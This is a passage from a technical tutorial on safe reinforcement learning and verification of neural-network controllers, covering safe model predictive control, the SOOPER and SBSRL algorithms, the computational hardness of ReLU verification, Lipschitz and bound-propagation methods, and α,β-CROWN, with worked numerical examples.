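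With γ close to 1 the condition is easier to meet, but it can still fail if the current step's cost is small compared with later costs. The guarantee still holds because the grid check tests the decrease in J directly. If J is a poor Lyapunov function, the algorithm certifies a smaller region or none.

### Plans that end where a fallback works

Predictive control does not need a grid over the state space, because it only has to check the states that the current plan might reach. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) require every plan to end in a terminal safe set, from which a given fallback controller keeps the plant within its limits forever.

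Since the model is uncertain, the planner predicts a set of possible states for every step, which Koller and colleagues represent as an ellipsoid. To compute the next ellipsoid, the planner linearises the rough model around the centre of the current one and passes the current ellipsoid through the linear model. It then enlarges the result to allow for the uncertainty of the Gaussian process, the curvature of the rough model, and the variation of the unknown part of the dynamics across the ellipsoid. Every ellipsoid must lie within the state limits, every input within the input limits, and the last ellipsoid within the terminal set.

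After each step, the controller tries to find a new plan. If it finds none, it continues with the old plan, which still leads to the terminal set, where the fallback takes over. The plant therefore stays within its limits at every step, however long it runs, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the small plant has a coefficient between 1.15 and 1.25, and the fallback works within 1 of the target (the terminal set). From x = 2, two steps of full correction lead to a state between 0.49 and 0.88, so the plan is valid. From x = 3, it takes five steps, and the final state can be anywhere between −0.71 and 0.95, which barely fits inside the terminal set. From x = 3.2, no fixed list of inputs works, because by the time the upper end of the range is within the terminal set, the range is wider than the set.

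A plan that corrects less when the state turns out lower than expected keeps the range of possible states narrower. Koller and colleagues include such feedback in their plans. They choose the gains beforehand because optimising them as well proved difficult.

The growing uncertainty also affects how long a plan should be. In simulations where the planner had to gather information about a pendulum, four-step plans worked best. One-step plans kept the pendulum within a single step of the terminal set, while five-step plans were too cautious at first because the predicted sets became too large.

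Such short, cautious plans are a poor guide to long-term performance, so the planner computes a second, longer plan for the task, using ordinary probabilistic predictions, and requires both plans to start with the same input. Planning for the task first and then picking the closest safe input would not be enough, as Koller and colleagues show with a small example. The state is an integer that must not fall below 0, and the controller can change it by −1, 0 or 1. Reaching −1 earns a reward of 2, and reaching 1 earns a reward of 1. At state 0, a planner that ignores the limit chooses −1. The closest safe input is 0, so the system stays at state 0 forever, although moving to 1 would be safe and earn a reward.

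In the main experiment, a simulated cart had to carry an upright pole along a rail and stop near the end without overshooting. Each setting had 48 runs, from six repetitions of eight episodes. A comparison controller without the safe plan enforced the limits only approximately, through probability constraints. It failed in 87.5% of runs when it planned 5 steps ahead, 10.4% with 10 steps and 18.7% with 15. With a two-step safe plan added, the controller had no failures in any of the three settings. At 15 steps, adding the safe plan had little effect on performance, with a final cost of 163 against 153 for the successful runs of the comparison controller. At 5 steps, the controller with the safe plan barely did the task, with a cost above 1,000.

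If we treat the 48 runs as independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence, even though none of them failed. The experiment also departs from the theory in two ways. β is again 2, and Koller and colleagues designed the fallback controller from a linearised version of the true system, which an engineer with an unknown plant would not have. The comparison shows how much having a fallback helps, but Koller and colleagues did the hardest part of the method, finding the fallback and its safe set, using information that learning is supposed to provide.

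### Switching to a cautious policy before the budget runs out

Two algorithms from 2026 apply to larger systems but use a weaker requirement, that the expected cost of an episode stays within a budget d. One of them, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) by Wendl and colleagues, starts from a cautious policy that meets the budget under every plausible model. This policy might come from a simulator or recorded data, and it may perform poorly.

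During an episode, a learned policy proposes the inputs. SOOPER applies the proposed input u at step t only if

(cost so far) + γ^t·Q(x, u) < d.

Before applying an input u at step t, SOOPER adds the discounted cost so far to γ^t Q, where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the controller applies u now and follows the cautious policy from then on. If the sum reaches the budget d, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose d = 5, γ = 0.99, and the discounted cost so far is 3 at step 20. An input with Q = 2.2 gives a total of 3 + 0.99^20 × 2.2 ≈ 4.80, so SOOPER applies it. An input with Q = 2.6 gives 5.13, so the cautious policy takes over.

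The safety proof is again by induction. The cautious policy meets the budget from the start, and each input that passes the test leaves enough budget for the cautious policy to finish the episode. In the proof, the switch lasts for the rest of the episode. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode of training. It assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the RKHS norm and a calibrated model.

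Finding the worst plausible model for Q is intractable, so SOOPER simulates the cautious policy in its best model and adds λ·σ(x, u) to the cost of each step. For the theorem to hold, λ has to be

λ = C·(γ/(1 − γ))·(1 + √n)·β/σ_w,

where n is the number of state variables, σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is at least as large as the highest possible cost of a step. For n = 1, C = 1, γ = 0.99, σ_w = 0.05 and β = 6.28, λ is about 25,000. If the model's standard deviation is only 0.001 throughout, the penalties then add about 2,500 to the estimated cost of an episode, although the true cost cannot exceed 100. With these values the cautious policy would take over at the first step. The theorem would still hold, but SOOPER could learn nothing beyond what the cautious policy shows it until the model was extremely accurate.

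The learned policy trains on simulated rollouts, where it can exceed the budget without consequences. A rollout ends when the switch to the cautious policy would happen, and the final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there. This rewards the learned policy for avoiding the switch if it can do better than the cautious one. The problem also no longer has an explicit constraint, so standard reinforcement learning methods can solve it.

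The best policy may look unsafe until the controller has collected more data about states that offer little reward, so SOOPER adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states. Wendl and colleagues prove that the total shortfall compared with the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero.

ActSafe, an algorithm from 2025, first explores without regard to reward and then looks for a good policy. It has a safety guarantee for the exploration phase, but its performance guarantee covers only the final policy. Wendl and colleagues point out that the algorithm may perform poorly before it reaches that policy.

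The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. They estimated each expected cost from 128 runs and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks and performed at least as well as the competing methods that also stayed within it. It also stayed within the budget when swinging up a pole using 64-by-64-pixel images. In another test, the cautious policy came from two million recorded transitions instead of a simulator, and SOOPER improved on it safely.

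SOOPER drove a remote-controlled race car with a control rate of 60 Hz. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator, and training continued on the real car. Over five seeds, the final reward was roughly twice that of the cautious policy, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout.

### Sampling plausible plants

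Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, enforces the budget, with a margin, on M dynamics functions drawn from the Gaussian process, instead of searching for the worst plausible model. As data come in, the algorithm clips every sampled function to the current confidence bounds.

The guarantee depends on at least one sample being within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

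M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

The exponential is a lower bound on the chance that a single sample is close enough. The function φ is defined so that exp(−φ(ζ)) is the chance that a function drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The term B²/2 allows for how far the true dynamics may be from the prior guess. Each of the n state variables has its own independent function, and all n must be close, so their probabilities multiply.

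For B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, a plant with two state variables needs about 66,000 samples, and one with four needs 1.5 billion.

A value of 3 for φ is probably too low, because ζ has to be tiny. The algorithm reduces the budget by ζ·√n·T²·C/σ_w, where T is the number of steps per episode and C is now the highest cost of a step. If the engineer is willing to give up 1 unit of the budget for the small plant, with T = 50, C = 1 and σ_w = 0.05, then ζ is 0.00002. With the Gaussian process from the previous section, φ is about 12.7 for states within 5 of the target. The plant would then need about 7 million samples, even though its coefficient is the only unknown.

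Vignola and colleagues describe the formula as a conservative worst-case bound that is necessary for a formal guarantee over a very general class of problems. In practice, they found that far fewer samples were enough to obtain safe policies. This is plausible because a policy can be safe on the true plant even if no sample is that close to it, but the proof does not cover using fewer samples than the formula requires.

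SBSRL also enforces exploration through a constraint that the expected uncertainty along a run must exceed a threshold. This constraint has no effect if the policy with the highest predicted reward already visits sufficiently uncertain states. The algorithm stops when no safe policy can reach the threshold, because there is then little left to learn. The SBSRL paper proves that this happens after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is nearly optimal among those the algorithm could reach from a safe starting policy through a continuous series of safe policies. If a better policy is separated from these by unsafe ones, SBSRL may never find it.

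With Gaussian-process models, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every training episode across five seeds on two simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model exceeded the budget on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a near-optimal policy faster than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

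The race-car experiment of Vignola and colleagues also ran at 60 Hz, but with three seeds. SBSRL improved the reward and kept the measured cost within the budget, while the version with only an average estimate had higher costs during training. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with the obstacle, so the budget limited the severity of collisions but did not rule them out.

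### Between the theorems and the race car

Neither hardware experiment satisfies the premises of its theorem, because both use neural ensembles, which are not guaranteed to be calibrated. Wendl and colleagues report that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were reliable in their experiments. This is useful evidence for those tasks, but the theorems require calibration at every state and input.

The car also has delays in its motors and tracking cameras, so the latest measurement does not contain everything that affects the next one, although the theorems assume that the controller knows the full state. Vignola and colleagues partly compensate by giving the networks the last five measurements, a total of 45 numbers.

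Even if all the premises held, individual runs could still exceed the budget, as Vignola and colleagues acknowledge. Koller and colleagues had already objected in 2019 that limits on expected cost allow arbitrarily large and frequent violations. This is somewhat overstated for costs that are never negative, because at most one run in ten can then cost ten times the budget or more. That rate is still far too high if such a run means a wrecked car.

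Experiments can also only estimate an expected cost from a finite number of runs. The theorem for SOOPER bounds the discounted cost, whereas the experiments measure the undiscounted cost. For the same budget, the undiscounted limit is stricter, so discounting does not explain the good results.

Both papers report averages over the seeds of the car experiment. Even if no training run broke the budget, the true share of runs that would break it could be as high as 45% given five runs, or 63% given three, at 95% confidence. The comparisons with simpler methods are more informative than these absolute rates, since leaving out the uncertainty raised the cost both in simulation and on the car.

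Finally, someone or something has to return the car to its starting position after every episode. The theorems also rely on these resets, because they assume that each episode begins with a fresh budget and in a state from which the cautious policy is safe. A chemical plant or a satellite cannot be reset this way. Both papers list learning without resets as future work, as well as guarantees for individual states rather than for expected cost.

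## Why neural networks are hard to bound

The grid check of Berkenkamp and colleagues requires a Lipschitz constant for the policy. For the two-neuron policy, one can read this constant off the formula. For a network with hundreds of neurons, the bounds have to be computed, and computing them exactly is impractical for all but fairly small networks.

### A function made of many pieces

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no neuron switches between inactive (outputting zero) and active, the network computes a linear function of its input plus a constant. The two-neuron policy has three such pieces, which meet at −1 and 1.

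With one input and one hidden layer of 32 neurons, a network has at most 33 linear pieces, because each neuron adds at most one switching point. Stacking the neurons in layers can produce far more. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives an example in which each layer has four neurons and turns the interval from 0 to 1 into a zigzag with four slopes. Each added layer repeats the zigzag inside every existing piece, so L layers produce 4^L pieces. With eight layers, the same 32 neurons produce 65,536 pieces. For networks with several inputs, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the largest possible number of pieces also grows exponentially with depth.

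Most networks probably have far fewer linear pieces than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, in a network with randomly initialized weights, the average number of pieces along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Its theory and experiments suggest that the number stays far below the maximum after training. But a guarantee concerns one particular network, and an average over random networks does not bound the number of pieces in that network.

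Testing cannot replace a bound, because a network can do anything between two tested points. Suppose training added three neurons to the policy of the small plant, with the combined output

2000 · [ReLU(x − 3) − 2·ReLU(x − 3.001) + ReLU(x − 3.002)].

This is zero except between 3 and 3.002, where it spikes to a height of 2. At x = 3.001 the control input is +1 instead of −1, and the next state is 4.60, which breaks the limit of 4. An engineer who tests the 801 states from −4 to 4 at intervals of 0.01 finds no difference between the old policy and the new one. Even 10,000 random tests have a 47% chance of missing every state that leads to a violation. A weight of 2,000 would look suspicious, but five layers that each multiply by 4.6 produce a similar slope.

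### How hard the exact problem is

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) addresses the problem of deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. In a safety check, the output constraints describe a violation, so such an input is a counterexample. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed input is easy to check, but a fast algorithm for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast algorithm is known.

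The proof translates a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. For a clause with the three values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

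which is 1 if at least one of the values is 1, and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of y over all n clauses, and it reaches n only if every clause is true. An algorithm that could always quickly tell whether the output reaches n would therefore solve 3-SAT.

A network's inputs are real numbers, so the proof also has to rule out values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. It uses the sum ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) with a small ε. For x between 0 and 1, this sum equals ε only at the two ends. Katz and colleagues required only that it lie between 0 and ε, which x = 0.5 also satisfies. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out flaws in this step and in another part of the proof and repairs them, so the theorem stands.

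Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), proving an upper limit on the output of such a network is hard in the worst case over any region of inputs that contains an open set, even a tiny box.

Neural networks are hard to bound because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Once we fix which neurons are active, the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. But n neurons allow 2^n combinations of active and inactive neurons. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified, prototypes for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have 300 ReLUs each, which gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations.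 Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids most of these combinations. It temporarily allows neuron values that violate the ReLU rule, corrects them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when the corrections fail. Reluplex proved, for example, that one network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

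Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that a little random noise does not remove the worst cases, even though it destroys exact coincidences between a network's weights. An adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 then shifts every weight. If some exact method ran in polynomial time on average for every network the adversary could choose, randomised algorithms could solve all problems in NP quickly, which few researchers believe. The proof uses networks in which the gap between safe and unsafe outputs grows with the length of the encoded problem, so the noise almost never changes the answer. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

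These results concern a single pass through a network. In a closed loop, the output affects the next input. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that, with no limit on time, it is undecidable whether any run from a given set of starting states ever reaches a given set of target states. This means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case, however long it runs. The problem remains undecidable with a single starting state, a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and a plant that only copies the control input into the next state.

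In the proof, the three state variables are the line number and two counters of a simple computer program. Each pass through the network executes one instruction, so the loop runs the program, and deciding whether it ever reaches the stop line is the halting problem. Over a fixed number of steps, a loop with a piecewise linear plant is equivalent to one deeper network, so the problem is NP-complete again. Undecidability means that no tool can decide the question for every loop, but proofs about particular loops are still possible, as the invariant set of the small plant shows.

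### Why products of layer norms overstate the slope

The fastest way to get a Lipschitz constant for a network is to multiply the norms of its weight matrices. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so the product is a valid bound. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes this bound as quick to compute but typically loose.

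In the two-neuron policy, the first layer has weights 1 and 1 and the output layer has weights −1 and 1, so each layer has norm √2. The product of the norms is 2, but the policy's slope never exceeds 1 in size. The output layer stretches most when the two neurons change in opposite directions, but the first layer always changes them in the same direction. Multiplying the norms combines the worst cases of the layers even when they cannot occur together.

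In the grid check with 100 cells, using 2 instead of 1 for the policy's constant raises the required decrease from 0.18 to 0.245. With the first three transitions as data, the check then succeeds only up to x = 2.88 instead of 3.13. The error also compounds with depth. Chaining ten copies of the policy, so that each takes the previous copy's output as its input, gives a network with ten hidden layers. This network only clips its input to the range from −1 to 1, so its true constant is 1, but the product of norms is 2^10 = 1,024. With that number, the required decrease would be about 67, and the check would fail everywhere.

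LipSDP, a method from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), considers all the neurons together. For the two-neuron policy we can do its calculation by hand. Suppose the state changes by d and the outputs of the two neurons change by p and q. The slope of ReLU is between 0 and 1, so p and q lie between 0 and d, and therefore p(d − p) ≥ 0 and q(d − q) ≥ 0. The policy's output changes by q − p, and

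(q − p)² ≤ (q − p)² + 2p(d − p) + 2q(d − q) = d² − (d − p − q)² ≤ d².

The output therefore never changes by more than the state does, which gives the exact constant, 1. The proof works because we multiplied both inequalities by 2 before adding them. For larger networks, LipSDP uses semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices, to search for the multipliers that give the smallest bound.

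This search becomes slow for deep and wide networks. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP and its faster variants are much less conservative than the product of norms but scale much less well. Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and with two hidden layers, even approximating it to within a fixed factor is NP-hard. Sampling the slope at many points gives a tighter estimate but not a guaranteed upper bound, because the samples can miss a small region where the slope is steeper.

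### Bounding the output over a region

A Lipschitz constant is one number for a whole region, whereas bound propagation calculates guaranteed limits on the output directly. A function with a known minimum shows how it works:

h(x) = |x| − |x − 0.5|, for x between −1 and 1.

This function is −0.5 for every x up to 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so its minimum is −0.5. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), we can write it as a network with four neurons:

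h(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x).

The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) lie between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) between 0 and 0.5, and ReLU(0.5 − x) between 0 and 1.5. These ranges give a lower bound on the output of 0 + 0 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −2. No x produces this value, because ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0.5 only at x = 1 and ReLU(0.5 − x) is 1.5 only at x = −1. Bounding the neurons separately ignores that they all depend on the same x.

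Linear bound propagation keeps that information by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x instead of constants. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0, and if l ≥ 0, it is exactly z. Otherwise

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For a lower bound on h, we need lower bounds on the neurons that h adds and upper bounds on those it subtracts:

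- ReLU(x) ≥ αx
- ReLU(−x) ≥ −α′x
- ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.25x + 0.25
- ReLU(0.5 − x) ≤ 0.75 − 0.75x

Together they give h(x) ≥ (α − α′ + 0.5)x − 1. With equal slopes, the right-hand side is 0.5x − 1, which falls to −1.5 at x = −1. With α = 0 and α′ = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −1 everywhere, and no other choice of slopes does better.

To improve the bound further, we split the region at x = 0. From −1 to 0, no neuron switches, so the formula is exact and gives h(x) = −x − (0.5 − x) = −0.5. From 0 to 1, the bounds on the first two neurons are exact, and the upper bounds on the other two become 0.5x and 0.5 − 0.5x. Their sum is 0.5, so h(x) ≥ x − 0.5, which is at least −0.5.

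| Method | Guaranteed lower bound on h |
|---|---|
| Each neuron separately | −2 |
| Linear bounds with equal slopes | −1.5 |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | −1 |
| Linear bounds after one split at x = 0 | −0.5 |
| True minimum | −0.5 |

Splitting helps the simplest method less. On a piece of width w to the left of zero, separate bounds give −0.5 − w, so we would need 100 pieces there to get within 0.01 of the true minimum.

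### The algorithm in α,β-CROWN

The program α,β-CROWN automates these steps for large networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the program tries to prove that a function F is positive throughout a box, a region with a lower and an upper limit for each input. F can contain several networks and combine any operations for which the program has linear bounds, including multiplication and sine. This makes the program useful for Lyapunov conditions and reachable sets, which combine a policy with the dynamics.

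The program works backwards from the output. It writes F as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron with a linear bound, a lower one if its weight is positive and an upper one if its weight is negative. It then substitutes the formulas for the neurons' inputs, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, and repeats these steps until only the original inputs remain. The minimum of a linear formula over a box is easy to compute because it occurs with each input at one of its limits. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The limits l and u for each neuron come from applying the same procedure to the part of the network before it.

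The α in the name stands for the adjustable slopes, which the program can tune by gradient descent. The program can also split on whether a neuron is active instead of splitting the box, and the β stands for the multipliers that bring this extra condition into the bound.

The program typically starts by looking for a counterexample, following the gradient of F downhill from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes a bound for the whole box. If that bound is not positive, it uses branch and bound, which splits the box, discards the parts where the bound is now positive, and keeps splitting the rest.

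Suppose an engineer wants to show that h(x) > −0.6. The search finds no counterexample, and the first lower bound, −1, is too low to prove the requirement. One split raises the bound to −0.5, so the answer is "verified". If the requirement is h(x) > −0.4 instead, any test at a negative x is a counterexample, so the answer is "falsified". If the run for h(x) > −0.6 reaches its time limit before the split, the answer is "unknown", even though the requirement is true. An unknown result means that the bounds were too loose for the available time, and the policy could be safe or unsafe.

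### The number of inputs

Branch and bound takes much more computation when a network has many inputs. Halving a box along every axis produces 2 parts with one input and 64 with six. The race-car networks of Vignola and colleagues take 45 measurements, and halving the range of each once would produce about 35 trillion parts. α,β-CROWN splits only where necessary, one axis at a time. A common rule is to choose the axis with the largest product of box width and coefficient size in the linear bound. On a graphics processor, the program can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but this offsets only about 15 doublings in the number of boxes.

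*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that no clever rule can avoid this growth in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. A network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n neurons each has at most about n^(kd) linear pieces, and a simple algorithm can check them all. For a policy like the pendulum's, with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, this limit is about a million pieces. With six inputs, it is about 10^18. The paper proves that checking every piece is essentially optimal under the same assumption. For a fixed depth, the exponent of the worst-case running time has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

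Splitting on neurons instead avoids dividing the input region, but k undecided neurons can lead to 2^k cases. It tends to work better for networks with many inputs when the region is small enough to leave few neurons undecided.

### Policies that have to jump

Some control tasks require a policy that changes abruptly. For example, suppose a robot drives at constant speed towards a post that blocks one metre on either side of its centre line. If the policy and the dynamics are continuous, the robot's sideways position when it reaches the post depends continuously on where it started. A robot that starts far to the left passes on the left and one that starts far to the right passes on the right, so some starting position in between leads into the post. Every ReLU network is continuous, so no ReLU policy is safe from all starting positions. A robot that can brake may stop in front of the post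 instead, but then it never reaches its goal.

Training can shrink the set of bad starts only by making the closed loop more sensitive. The outcome has to change by two metres across this set, so if the set is one millimetre wide, the loop must stretch distances by a factor of 2,000. A robot that reacts early can spread this stretching over 20 steps, at a factor of 1.46 per step. One that sees the post late must do most of the stretching in a single step, which makes the policy nearly discontinuous. Either way, the stretching loosens Lipschitz bounds and multi-step predictions. Designers can avoid the problem by having separate logic choose left or right once and remember the choice. They can then verify a smooth policy for each side.

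### Small and unusual changes to the input

A steep policy is also sensitive to measurement errors. A sensor error of 0.001 changes the two-neuron policy's control input by at most 0.001, but with the spike added near x = 3, the same error can change it by 2, from full correction in one direction to full correction in the other.

Experiments have found similar weaknesses in trained policies. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Sandy Huang and colleagues made Atari-playing policies score much worse by changing their input images too slightly to affect a human player. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to compete against simulated humanoid robots. These opponents won reliably through seemingly random movements, without directly altering the victims' sensor readings. The victims had learned by playing against capable opponents,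 so these movements put them in situations unlike any in their training.

An attacker searched for the inputs in both experiments, so the results don't show how often ordinary sensor noise would cause a failure. But a guarantee has to cover every input within the stated error, including those an attacker would choose. Such guarantees can be proved for some networks. Katz and colleagues proved that no small change to certain inputs of the collision-avoidance networks alters the advice.

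### Proofs after retraining

A proof about a network applies to its exact weights. Suppose further training changes the two-neuron policy to u = 1 − 0.95·ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1), a 5% change in one weight. From x = 4, the control input is −0.75 and the next state is 4.05, so the guarantee for the limit of 4 no longer holds. In reinforcement learning the weights change at every update, so an engineer who wants a guarantee throughout training has to repeat the check for every version that will control the plant.

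*Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* (Talukder and Kumar, 2021) avoids this by proving stability for a whole class of policies. Each policy is a fixed linear controller plus a network, and the method computes a Lipschitz bound within which every network is stabilising. Training can then change the weights as long as the network stays within the bound.

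The idea also works for the small plant. If u = −1.2x + p(x), where p is the network and p(0) = 0, the closed loop is x(t+1) = p(x(t)), so any network with a Lipschitz constant below 1 brings the state to zero. If the plant's coefficient can be anywhere from 1.15 to 1.25, the constant has to be below 0.95. The guaranteed region is smaller, however, because the argument requires the control input to stay within its limits, and this is certain only for |x| up to about 0.46. The engineer also needs a reliable upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and a loose bound rules out many networks that would have been safe.

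### How much of the difficulty comes from the network

A nonlinear plant is hard to verify with any controller. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that the safety problem is undecidable for nonlinear plants whether or not the controller is a network. Schilling and Zimmermann note that it is undecidable for sufficiently complex plants with no controller at all, and they had earlier proved the same for controllers that are simple decision trees. Networks are not always the harder functions to handle, either. In the slides for *Correct-by-Learning Methods for Reliable Control*, Gao reports that dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, often copes better with fairly small networks than with polynomials. (These networks use tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU.)

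These facts show that replacing the network would not make verification easy in general, but they matter less for a certificate-based proof, which only has to check a single step. If the plant is linear and the certificate simple, the network is what makes this check slow. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program if every neuron just passes its input on, which makes the network a linear policy.

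Limits on the control input split a linear policy into pieces. The two-neuron policy, for example, is the linear policy u = −x with its output clipped to the allowed range. With m actuators, each one can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so a clipped linear policy has at most 3^m pieces. For a drone with four motors, this bound is 81 pieces, few enough to check easily. A polynomial policy has no pieces, but deciding whether a polynomial of degree two or higher stays positive over a box is NP-hard in general.

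| Difficulty | Neural network | Polynomial policy | Linear policy with clipped output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one step with a linear plant | NP-hard | NP-hard in general | Easy with few actuators |
| Computing the Lipschitz constant | NP-hard | NP-hard in general | Easy to bound by the norm of the gain matrix |
| Passing an obstacle left or right | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| New proof after a parameter changes | Needed, often slow | Needed, often slow | Needed, usually quick |
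| Nonlinear plant over unlimited time | Undecidable in general | Undecidable in general | Undecidable in general |

If the learned model of the plant is also a neural network, switching to a linear policy still leaves a network in the closed loop, and any proof that uses the model has to bound that network.

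## Proving requirements for a neural controller in closed loop

Engineers prove requirements for a particular closed loop in two main ways. One is to find a certificate, such as a Lyapunov or barrier function, whose guarantee holds for all time. The other is to compute reachable sets, which contain the states the loop can be in after each step, up to a fixed horizon.

### Learning a policy together with its certificate

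For the small plant, we could guess the Lyapunov function V(x) = |x|. With a larger plant and a neural policy, a guess rarely works, so V usually becomes a second neural network, and an algorithm trains it together with the policy. But training enforces the Lyapunov condition only at sample states, and a proof needs it everywhere. Counterexample-guided synthesis therefore alternates between training and checking:

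1. Train both networks to satisfy the condition at a set of sample states.
2. Search for a state where the condition fails. If there is one, add it to the samples and go back to training.
3. If the search finds nothing, run a verifier. It either proves the condition for the whole region or returns a part of the region where it could not, which supplies new samples.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use this loop for plants in continuous time, where V must have a negative rate of change instead of falling from one step to the next. For every sample x, their training penalises the amounts by which V(x) and its rate of decrease fall short of ε|x|², where ε is a small positive number. They first train V to resemble a multiple of |x|², because training may fail if both networks start from random weights. Their search follows the gradient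 of the penalty uphill from many starting states. In one example they add a particle swarm, which needs no gradients. These searches take little computation compared with the verifier, so it makes sense to run them first.

To follow the loop on the small plant, let the policy be u = −kx, clipped to the range from −1 to 1, so that k = 1 gives the two-neuron policy. We keep V(x) = |x| and require V to fall by at least 10% per step from every state within 3 of the target. Suppose training has reached k = 2.3 with samples at 1, 2 and 3. Their next states are 0.2, 1.4 and 2.6, so all three samples meet the condition. From x = 0.4, however, the input is −0.92 and the next state is −0.44, which is further from the target. Near zero, the closed loop multiplies the state by 1.2 − 2.3 = −1.1 at each step, so it is unstable. With 0.4 among the samples, training lowers k to 2.1, where the factor is −0.9.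 The verifier can then prove that the condition holds everywhere within 3 of the target.

The loop of training and verification may never end, even if suitable networks exist. If it does end, the proof doesn't depend on how the training went, because the verifier checks the final weights.

Li and colleagues say that training on counterexamples typically needs specially designed starting weights and can produce networks that are hard to verify. Their alternative, certified training, divides the region into boxes and penalises each box where the verifier's bound fails to prove the condition. Gradient descent can reduce this penalty because bound propagation consists of differentiable operations. If training cannot improve the bound on a box enough, the algorithm splits the box. The resulting networks are easier to verify because training optimises the bounds directly. For a planar quadrotor,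 a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables, certified training gave a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### A level set inside a box

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues use, works on boxes, but a box is rarely invariant. Suppose the state consists of a position and a speed, each between −1 and 1, and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. From the corner where both equal 1, the next position is 1.1, whatever the controller does. An invariant set has to leave out this corner. Level sets of the form V(x) < ρ can do so, since their shape depends on V. Requiring V to decrease throughout the box would be too strict, because it would include corners that the proof does not need. Li and colleagues warn that such a check is likely to fail even when V is a valid certificate.

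They keep the box but turn the condition into an implication. If V(x) is below ρ, then V must fall and the next state must be in the box. "If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so for every x in the box, the verifier has to prove

V(x) ≥ ρ, or [V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in the box].

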